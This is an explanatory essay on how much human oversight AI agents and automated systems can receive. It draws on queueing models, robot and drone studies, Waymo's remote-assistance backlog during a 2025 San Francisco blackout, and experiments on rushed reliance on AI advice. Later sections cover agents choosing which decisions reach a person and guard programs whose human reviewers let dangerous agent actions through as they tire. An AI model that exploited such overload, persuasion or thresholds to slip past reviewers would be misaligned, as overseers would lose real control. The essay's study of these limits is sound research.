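The wait depends on the number of machines. If the times vary at random, as they do in the doctor's queue, each of six machines would wait almost 3 minutes every time it needed help. Each of four would wait about 1.3 minutes, and putting that wait into the formula gives four machines again. Four is therefore a more consistent estimate for this example, and it would keep the operator busy about 60% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. For the doctor, 70% would mean 21 decisions an hour, compared with the 30 she could complete if she never stopped.

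A machine can also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs her. The doctor's queue leaves out this delay because the doctor in it always knows who is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell classed such delays as loss of situation awareness and expected them to be the hardest part of the wait to model. These delays can arise from overload, or from boredom when the machines run well for a long time.

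### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the simple version in 2004 with robots that searched simulated mazes. They first tried to measure neglect time by starting a robot and timing how long it made progress, but the figures were consistently too high. In practice, people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust them with long ones. The researchers switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another.

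In the main test, eight people raced each other for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out, the average number moving. People kept 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they bounced off and tried again, and 5.11 when they could plan a way round. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave almost the same interaction effort for all three types, as the equation predicts for robots with identical controls. With fewer obstacles in the maze, people kept 9.09 of the planning robots moving. With a smaller screen, which forced them to scroll, the number fell to 3.97.

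The equation fitted less well when a single robot took up nearly all of a person's attention. Effort per robot also rose slightly but steadily as people ran more of them, probably because they had to monitor more robots and remember what each was doing. Assuming a fixed interaction time is therefore too optimistic for large teams. Olsen and Wood also counted a robot as active if it was moving, and their robots never crashed. Their figures measure how many robots a person can keep busy, and the number a person could reliably stop from doing damage may be lower.

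Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The missions ran faster than real time, and unexpected events forced the operators to replan 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. On average, a drone waited 264 seconds for the operator to notice its problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. Waiting to be noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

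Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The number fell least with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with that version, operators missed drones that needed their attention. Operators struggled most with the version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing, which led to long queues late in the session.

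Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Everyone supervised four drones, so the researchers calculated the limits rather than observing anyone reach them. They also inferred that an operator had missed a problem when she did nothing on the screen, but she may have been thinking for some of that time. Still, unnoticed problems caused so much more delay than the queue that halving that delay would probably have helped more than eliminating the queue.

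Software can direct the operator's attention more successfully. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators found 20% more targets and scanned 26% more of the search area when software suggested what to do next. They guessed that they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the advice and 6.83 without it, but the tests of sense of control in triage and driving are a reason to be careful with these estimates.

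Averages can make a team look safer than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of single robots learning manual tasks to estimate that ten robots would occupy one person for 8.5% to 30.8% of her time, depending on the task. She would be free most of the time, but the paper points out that its estimate puts no limit on how many robots might need her at once. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a dynamic model partly because a single number for a whole mission cannot show when the operator will be overloaded.

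### Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also sends a request to a remote human assistant to check that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until the assistant replies.

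Waymo's assistants advise its cars but do not steer them. According to the company's letter to the US senator Edward Markey (2026), a car can reject the advice, which usually arrives in "a matter of seconds". Each assistant answers requests one at a time from a shared pool instead of watching particular cars, so the arrangement closely resembles a queue with many servers.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking the cars or returning them to the depot.

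Between noon and 11 pm, the cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than the backlog, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused the backlog.

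According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city also faced a queue when it tried to reach the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold.

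Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. Estimating their workload also requires the number of requests they receive. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Nobody outside Waymo can therefore calculate its assistants' utilisation on an ordinary day or on the day of the power cut.

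A rough calculation suggests the total work may have been manageable. If each of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 people. But the assistants also had to help cars in other cities, some checks may have taken much longer, and Waymo may have had fewer people on duty. Timing matters too, because a group that could easily handle 7,000 short requests spread over a day could fail badly if a large share of them came within an hour.

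The power cut also violated the assumption that requests arrive independently. It darkened hundreds of intersections, so many cars needed confirmation at the same time, and a car waiting for an answer could hold up others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. An assistant who takes requests one by one from a pool can't easily do that. Delays could therefore cause more delays, whereas in the simple model the length of the queue doesn't affect how fast requests arrive.

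The decisions themselves were simple. An assistant had to look at an intersection and judge whether the car could cross, which normally takes seconds, and the great majority of the stopped cars eventually drove on. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. Waymo's explanation is consistent with his. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

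### What adds capacity, and what it costs

Adding people is the most direct way to shorten the wait, and it works very well when reviewers are almost fully busy. If a second doctor joins the queue at 28 decisions an hour, the mean wait falls from 28 minutes to about half a minute. But each doctor is then idle more than half the time, which is hard to justify in a hospital short of staff. The two must also keep each other informed about the beds they share. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at the San Francisco hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Such a reserve would have little to do on most days, and its members would need regular practice to be useful when called.

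Two people can also divide the work by type of task. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, two people supervise twelve robots. One stays nearby to watch and reset them, and the other takes over remotely when a robot gets into difficulty. The person nearby can notice new problems while her colleague is busy solving one, which addresses the longest delay in the drone experiment. But the remote operator has not watched the robot beforehand and depends on her colleague, or on a predictive model, to notice the problem.

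Batching means checking similar cases together. If the doctor at 28 decisions an hour could review five similar patients in 6 minutes instead of 10, her utilisation would drop from 93% to 56%. But the first of the five would wait almost 9 minutes on average for the fifth to arrive, and one mistaken judgement could affect all five. Waymo has since adopted something similar by marking a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests about dark signals. This saves a great deal of attention if the marking is right, but a person looks at fewer individual intersections, so more depends on the car's decisions.

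Cutting the average check from 2 minutes to 90 seconds at 28 decisions an hour shortens the mean wait from 28 minutes to 3.5. A better display can save some of that time without making the check worse. Olsen and Wood's smaller screen raised the effort per robot by between 25% and 46%, so poor interfaces evidently waste attention. If the operator instead saves the 30 seconds by looking at less evidence, she reaches more cases in time but knows less about each. Markey's office describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The case shows that a prompt human answer can make matters worse, though the office does not establish that haste was to blame.

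Having AI prepare cases for the operator does not always shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which AI drafts the work and people check it. Drafting takes almost no human time, but people still have to spend time checking, and errors they miss may come back later as extra work. Waits can lengthen if checking times become more variable or if review and rework bring the team closer to full load. A manager who measures only how quickly people finish a typical task would miss these delays.

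Slowing the machines down gives the operator more time between interventions. In Olsen and Wood's test, people kept an average of 1.62 bouncing robots moving at the highest speed and 4.44 at a fifth of that speed. The number of moving robots almost tripled, but the total distance they covered, calculated as their number times their speed, fell by about 45%. Olsen and Goodrich had already warned that a slower robot can be left alone for longer but still do its job worse. If an agent in an emergency unit worked more slowly, the doctor would have time to check each admission, but patients the agent had not yet sorted would get worse.

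Designers can instead make it safer for the machine to wait. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if no remote assistant responded, a truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This takes the truck out of service, and it works only if there is somewhere safe to stop. When a Waymo car stopped to wait in a dark intersection, traffic built up behind it.

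## Accepting or rejecting AI advice when time is short

When a doctor catches up with her queue by looking at less evidence, the cost to her control depends on what she leaves out.

Suppose the agent recommends the ordinary ward for a new patient. If the doctor has time, she reads the record and forms her own view before looking at the recommendation. If the two differ, she looks for the reason, which might be a blood value that she missed or that the agent misread. Then she accepts or rejects the advice. Under a deadline, she will usually still read the recommendation, which takes a second, and click to accept or reject it, because the software won't continue until she does. She saves time mainly by skimming the record or by not investigating a disagreement. If she skips the record altogether, she has no view of her own to compare with the advice and can't notice that it is wrong.

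Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much people look at before they decide. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants saw each bag only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image they uncovered. For half of the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether there was a weapon inside. The group with 5 seconds detected weapons less well and uncovered less of the image in bags without a weapon, where a thorough search has to cover everything. The aid did not make up for the lost time, and people did worse with it overall, which the researchers attribute to its moderate reliability.

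### Measuring how far advice moves people

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that she moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the doctor puts a patient's chance of survival at 40%, the agent estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gives the advice is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, because she moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards it. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative number means she moved away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate.

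The weight of advice doesn't show whether the person was right to move towards the advice. For decisions to accept or reject, two separate rates measure this: how often she accepts right suggestions and how often she rejects wrong ones. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses the standard terms "misuse" for accepting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting right advice. The rate of rejecting wrong suggestions comes closest to measuring control, because it shows how many of the agent's mistakes the person can stop. But it means little without the other rate, because someone who rejected everything would stop every mistake without using any judgement.

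### What a deadline changes

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

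These figures come from a variant of the formula that keeps every result between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. Because it ignores direction, someone who moves from 40 to 30 when the advice is 60 scores 0.25, although she moved away from the advice. People also judge the same image differently from one fortnight to the next, and if haste makes their judgments more erratic, the score could rise without any increase in reliance. But a separate statistical model that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the influence of the AI's prediction on the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the influence of the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

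Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether the advice led people to abandon right answers. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, so time pressure did not make such errors more common. It may have made them larger, since these estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure. The AI's advice reduced the average error over all the images, but it led participants from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one only 29 times, slightly fewer than the 38 times it did the reverse.

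*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect among laypeople. For 20 minutes, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens, following a different set of rules for each patient. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked without a timer. Others saw a countdown for the whole session and a target of 60 seconds per patient, which they could overrun. Participants earned 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one.

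| Form of help | Average score, without and with timer | Seconds per patient, without and with timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown at once | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

People without AI scored much lower when they had to hurry, while those with AI scored only slightly lower. A manager who looked only at the scores would miss that people who saw the advice at once followed 59% of the bad recommendations with the timer and 41% without it. They also worked faster with the timer, so they received more recommendations of every kind. At these speeds, someone would treat about 16 patients in 20 minutes without the timer and follow roughly 3 bad recommendations, compared with about 29 patients and roughly 7 bad recommendations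 with it.

This measure of reliance includes cases where people settled for a medicine that would have worked, so it overstates how often they followed advice that was simply wrong. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and their reliance on advice shown at once rose only from 51% to 56%, which could easily be chance. The alternation may have hidden part of the effect, because people kept up their hurried habits after the timer disappeared. If hospital staff do the same, a morning rush could affect how they check advice during a quiet afternoon.

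In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The verdict improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. Even with its help, they were less accurate on average than the system alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment gives little evidence about how time pressure affects whether people reject errors. An earlier version with different faces found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, perhaps because participants were already very accurate without help. People may rely more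 on a system mainly when time pressure has made their own judgement worse.

### Whether the advice comes first

People under a deadline tend to stay close to whatever they considered first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) draws this conclusion from two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI system's prediction at the start of a task and found that those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice only after participants had given a first answer, and those with more time were more likely to give up that answer and accept the advice. A deadline may therefore increase reliance on AI when the advice comes first and reduce it when the person answers first.

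The order of advice and inspection also mattered in two experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. The shorter time harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but harmed only those working alone when it came afterwards. Asking people to inspect the image first thus seems to protect the team's performance from time pressure, although people with an aid still mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

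Answering before seeing the advice also takes longer. Under Swaroop and colleagues' timer, people who did so took 55 seconds per patient, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice at once, or about 65 decisions an hour instead of 88. The extra time may be worthwhile for some people and cases. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into those who followed more bad advice and those who followed less, a difference that stayed fairly stable through the session. Among the more reliant half, showing the advice after a first answer raised accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70% under time pressure. The less reliant half gained little from the delay. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that a system could sort people this way accurately on a busy ward.

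An AI system that waits for the person before giving advice may also give it too late. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians with trauma training on 12 simulated cases based on real patients at a children's hospital. Participants listened to a report of about 90 seconds on each case and had to decide, no later than 30 seconds after it ended, whether the patient needed blood or neurosurgery. In half of the cases, a simulated AI system summarised the findings during the report and made a recommendation at the end, which was wrong for a quarter of the decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with this help as without AI.

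In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had already answered and gone on to the next case before it appeared. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. They saw a right recommendation in 203 decisions and used it to correct a mistake 15 times, but 51 times they kept a wrong answer they had already chosen. These results show that late advice can leave a person's judgement independent but also fail to correct it. Mastrianni and colleagues gave everyone the same deadline, so the results can't show how these clinicians would have behaved with more time.

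### How accuracy can rise while control falls

A hurried team can make fewer errors overall than a careful one even though the person stops fewer of the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and each has only one alternative. Rejecting a suggestion then leads to the right decision if the suggestion was wrong and to an error if it was right.

| | Ample time | Haste |
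|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions stopped, out of 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40 | 70 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Total errors | 85 | 79 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 92.1% |

When rushed, the person accepts 30 more wrong suggestions but avoids 36 errors that she would have caused by rejecting correct ones, so the team makes six fewer errors. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would record an improvement, even though its doctor now stops half as many of the agent's mistakes.

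The hurried doctor is only slightly worse at recognising a bad suggestion. With ample time she rejects 105 suggestions, and 57% of those rejections are justified. When hurried she rejects only 39, but 77% of those rejections are justified, because she objects only when something looks clearly wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates the ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones from the readiness to reject them. Its measure of ability, d′, is 0 for someone who is guessing. Her d′ is 1.9 with ample time and 1.8 when hurried, so nearly all the change is in her readiness to object.

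Whether haste reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the agent is wrong. If w of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong and the doctor's rejection rates stay the same, the totals are

errors with ample time = 0.40 × w + 0.05 × (1,000 − w)

errors in haste = 0.70 × w + 0.01 × (1,000 − w)

The two teams make the same number of errors when about 118 of the agent's suggestions are wrong. With 200 wrong suggestions, the careful doctor's team makes 120 errors and the hurried doctor's team makes 148. A new variant of the virus could make the agent less reliable, so that hurrying goes from a small advantage to a large disadvantage. The hurried doctor would then need to notice the change while accepting almost every suggestion.

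Some experiments have found that people perform better with an automated aid when they are under time pressure. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with it and did at least as well as the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit with either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. Time pressure can therefore help, but not dependably, and when it does, it is because people overrule the aid less often.

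### When pressure has other effects

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that haste does not always simply make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. They asked about 300 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people score only about 55% unaided. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half of the time. They measured how often people used right advice to correct a mistake, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong.

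Every participant worked under three payment schemes. One paid 50 cents for each right answer, another also took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the right answer came within 30 seconds. The time limit mostly made people worse on both measures, most clearly when the advice came with a fluent written explanation. Greater compliance alone would not explain a fall in both, which suggests that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. But across all the conditions, the researchers' statistical models showed a clear decline only in how often people kept right answers against wrong advice. Some people did simply comply. One participant in Haduong and Smith's study reported following the AI whenever there was a time limit and looking for typing errors in the other reviews.

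Participants in the timed condition answered in 20 seconds on average, although they had 30. Without the limit they took about 30 seconds, so most would have had nearly enough time at their normal pace. They seem to have rushed because the deadline made them anxious. A hospital may therefore cause some of this harm by displaying a countdown, even when the doctor has enough time.

Haduong and Smith found that the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answers but hardly changed their accuracy, although the pair had expected it to improve judgement. People who saw the advice with important words highlighted became better at using it when it was right, while those who read a written explanation became worse.

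Other studies of incentives have produced conflicting results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an imperfect aid. When more money was at stake, they were more likely to reject wrong advice and to check the advice with a calculator, which carried a penalty. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found the opposite effect on wrong advice among 52 people who diagnosed a fictitious bone disease in virtual creatures. One group could lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. This group took longer over its diagnoses with AI support than the low-stakes group, but followed more wrong advice.

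The results may differ because the people choosing vehicles had a calculator and could check whether the aid was right. Johnson suggests that his participants found it hard to verify their own judgements and deferred to the AI when they felt uncertain. Haduong and Smith's participants had no good way to check a review either. Incentives may help when extra effort gives people better evidence, but otherwise they may only make people worry for longer. Johnson's sample was small, and no experiment has directly compared situations where people can and cannot check the AI's advice.

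Urgency may also weaken people's self-confidence. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 participants help an AI agent that played the video game Pac-Man and occasionally asked them which way to go. In one round they could take as long as they liked, and in another the agent ignored answers that took more than five seconds. The researchers found that urgency lowered participants' confidence in their own work but did not affect their trust in the agent. Low confidence could in turn make people rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who had been surer of their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, though this result was only just statistically significant. More experienced pathologists also gave it less weight, and that result was much clearer.

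People can rely more on an automated tool and still think for themselves. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues simulated missile-strike planning and found that people used the automation more often when time grew short, but found no significant change in how people solved the problem. A doctor who asks an agent to sort records so that she can spend her time on the hard ones may still control the result.

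### Whether explanations help

An explanation should let the doctor catch a mistake without redoing all of the agent's work. It saves time only if reading and checking it is quicker than the work it replaces. If it replaces no work and adds 15 seconds to a two-minute check, then at 25 decisions an hour she is busy 94% of the time instead of 83%, and the mean wait rises from 10 minutes to about 34. In TNO's triage study, the professionals left most explanations unread because reading them took too long.

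Transparency means showing people how a system reaches its advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency makes up for a shorter deadline. Participants accepted or rejected an aid's advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, deciding after 12 seconds in one condition and 25 in the other. In a similar task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the low-transparency display showed how heavily the aid weighted features such as fuel consumption, and the high-transparency display also showed how the aid made its calculations.

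Tatasciore and Loft found that people with less time judged the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved their accuracy and trust, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. A hospital could therefore have good reason to make its agent more transparent, but it could not expect this to make up for giving its doctors less time.

A well-designed display doesn't have to slow people down. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies people decided as quickly or faster with transparency, and that it typically helped them accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In other studies it had no benefit or made people more inclined to agree with the advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that people decided faster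 with more information on the display, but decided better only when they also had a recommendation. They seemed to scrutinise the information more when they had no recommendation. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, clinicians did not clearly improve with an AI summary alone either, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

People can also rely on an aid's displayed reasons instead of checking its advice. In the experiment where participants could verify advice with a calculator, those with the more transparent aid did so less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They may have saved time, but they did not use it to catch more mistakes.

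Fluent explanations are also risky because language models can write them for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Haduong and Smith used written explanations from ChatGPT, which could generate reasons for calling the same review either genuine or fake. Without extra pressure, these explanations helped people accept right advice and resist wrong advice, but time pressure cancelled the benefit.

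*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of an AI's explanation affects people's decisions. The study asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but the increase was statistically clear only for the neutral style, and it was smaller when the language became extreme.

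An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. Participants had no deadline. The explanations appeared word by word, and Marusich and colleagues started timing only when the text was complete, so the response times leave out most of the time spent reading. Even so, people took much longer to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations.

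A short explanation that people can compare with the evidence should suit a deadline better. Swaroop and colleagues used explanations that named a single symptom leading to the recommended medicine, which participants could check against the rules. Participants still followed most of the bad advice when it appeared immediately and the timer was running, perhaps partly because the explanation for an inferior medicine was true. The medicine did treat the alien, and participants had to compare it with the other options to find a better one. The doctor with one bed left has a similar problem. If the agent recommends the man because he is younger, she can quickly confirm his age, but she still has to read the woman's record to judge whether he should have the bed.

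## Letting the machine choose which decisions reach the person

If the doctor has to read two records before she can judge one recommendation, she will run short of time when every patient comes with a recommendation. An agent that settled the routine cases itself and asked her only about the hard ones would give her more time for each hard one. But the agent would then also decide which patients need her judgement, a decision that used to be hers.

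For every patient, the agent scores how risky, uncertain or morally sensitive the decision is and compares the score with a threshold that its designers chose beforehand. The agent decides and acts if the score is below the threshold, but passes the case to the doctor and waits for her answer if the score is above it.

The agent can err by acting on a case that needed a person or by asking about one that did not. A lower threshold for asking prevents some wrong actions but leads to more needless questions. The doctor notices every needless question because it interrupts her, but she may never learn of a case that the agent should have referred to her. Staff will therefore complain mostly about interruptions, and designers who act on those complaints may raise the threshold further than is safe.

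### A threshold for moral decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built agents of this kind for simulated firefighting, with help from the Rotterdam fire brigade. The agents scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. To obtain the scoring rules, the researchers asked firefighters which features of a fire mattered most, had 54 people rate situations that combined those features, and fitted a formula to the ratings. One decision was whether to send firefighters into the building to rescue a critically injured victim. If the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the formula reduces to

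sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building collapses

With 40 minutes left, the score is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. The researchers gave the less autonomous agent a threshold of 3.5, so it would pass this decision to the operator. The more autonomous agent has a threshold of 5.0, so it would make the decision alone unless fewer than about 29 minutes remained.

The two thresholds lie on either side of 4.2, the score at which people rating the situations began, on average, to feel uncomfortable with an agent deciding. Comfort is a reasonable guide to what the public will accept, but it doesn't show whether a person would decide better than the agent. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for which moral decisions should be left to people.

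They then recruited 72 participants from their university and personal contacts, most of them between 25 and 34 years old. Each participant supervised a robot that searched 14 offices for victims, once with the less autonomous agent and once with the more autonomous one. A minute in the game lasted six seconds, and a round took at most 15 minutes of real time. Besides rescuing victims, the team had to decide whether to search for victims or fight the fire, whether to put out a fire before evacuating somebody, and whether to send firefighters in to find the source. The less autonomous agent passed 71% of the decisions to the participant and the more autonomous one 19%. Participants could take a decision back from either agent or hand one to it.

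Every participant saw the sensitivity score and who would decide. One group received no further explanation. A second also saw how much each feature, such as the time until collapse, had added to the score. The third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead.

Participants found the less autonomous agent more ethical and sincere, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the other. They were also more comfortable with how it divided the decisions, and they changed that division less often. They did not clearly trust one agent's competence more than the other's. Of the 72 participants, only 38 noticed any difference between the agents, although one had passed them almost four times as many decisions. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference.

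The researchers also scored each participant's meaningful human control. They used the lowest of five measures: a rating of experienced control, a quiz about the situation, a quiz about the agent, a log of whether the participant intervened at the right moments, and a rating of moral responsibility. They chose the lowest, reasoning that a person who understands everything but never intervenes does not have control. Scores averaged 51% with the less autonomous agent and 47% with the more autonomous one.

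Part of this small difference comes from the scoring. The less autonomous agent escalated everything above 3.5, so a participant who never intervened would have got full marks for intervening correctly. With the more autonomous agent, participants had to take back every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 to get full marks. Intervention was the weakest of the five measures in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and in 1% with the less autonomous one.

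Even so, the study's most useful result comes from the log. Participants could see each score and had a button for taking decisions back from the agent, but they took back only 27% of the decisions that, by the researchers' standard, they should have. An organisation that sets a high threshold and relies on staff to reclaim the cases they care about should therefore expect them to reclaim rather few.

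Explaining the consequences made participants take back more decisions. With the more autonomous agent, this effect grew once the score rose above about 4.1, while the other two groups intervened about equally often at high and low scores. One participant's reason was that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". The explanations had no clear effect on trust or on the overall control score. Verhagen and colleagues recommend involving people more and explaining consequences, but their experiment does not show that either saves lives, because most participants rescued every victim whichever agent they had.

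### When more questions make oversight worse

People who review decisions for hours get tired, so involving them more has a drawback that a 15-minute game may not reveal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan examined this problem in the oversight of AI agents that write software and can run commands, delete files or publish code. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score and either lets it run or asks a person to approve it. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions chosen to be difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked.

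Turan then assigned a penalty to each error: 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that the guard should have blocked. If an action is either safe or bad enough to block, asking gives the lower expected penalty whenever the chance that the action is bad exceeds about 2%. Few difficult actions are that clearly safe, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to ask about practically every safe one as well.

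These prices treat the three-hundredth question of the day as no more costly than the first. Turan therefore added a reviewer whose reliability falls after a set number of reviews, which the model calls capacity. Beyond that point,

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

until it reaches a minimum of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th review she catches 60% of them, and from the 65th onwards only 20%.

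| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
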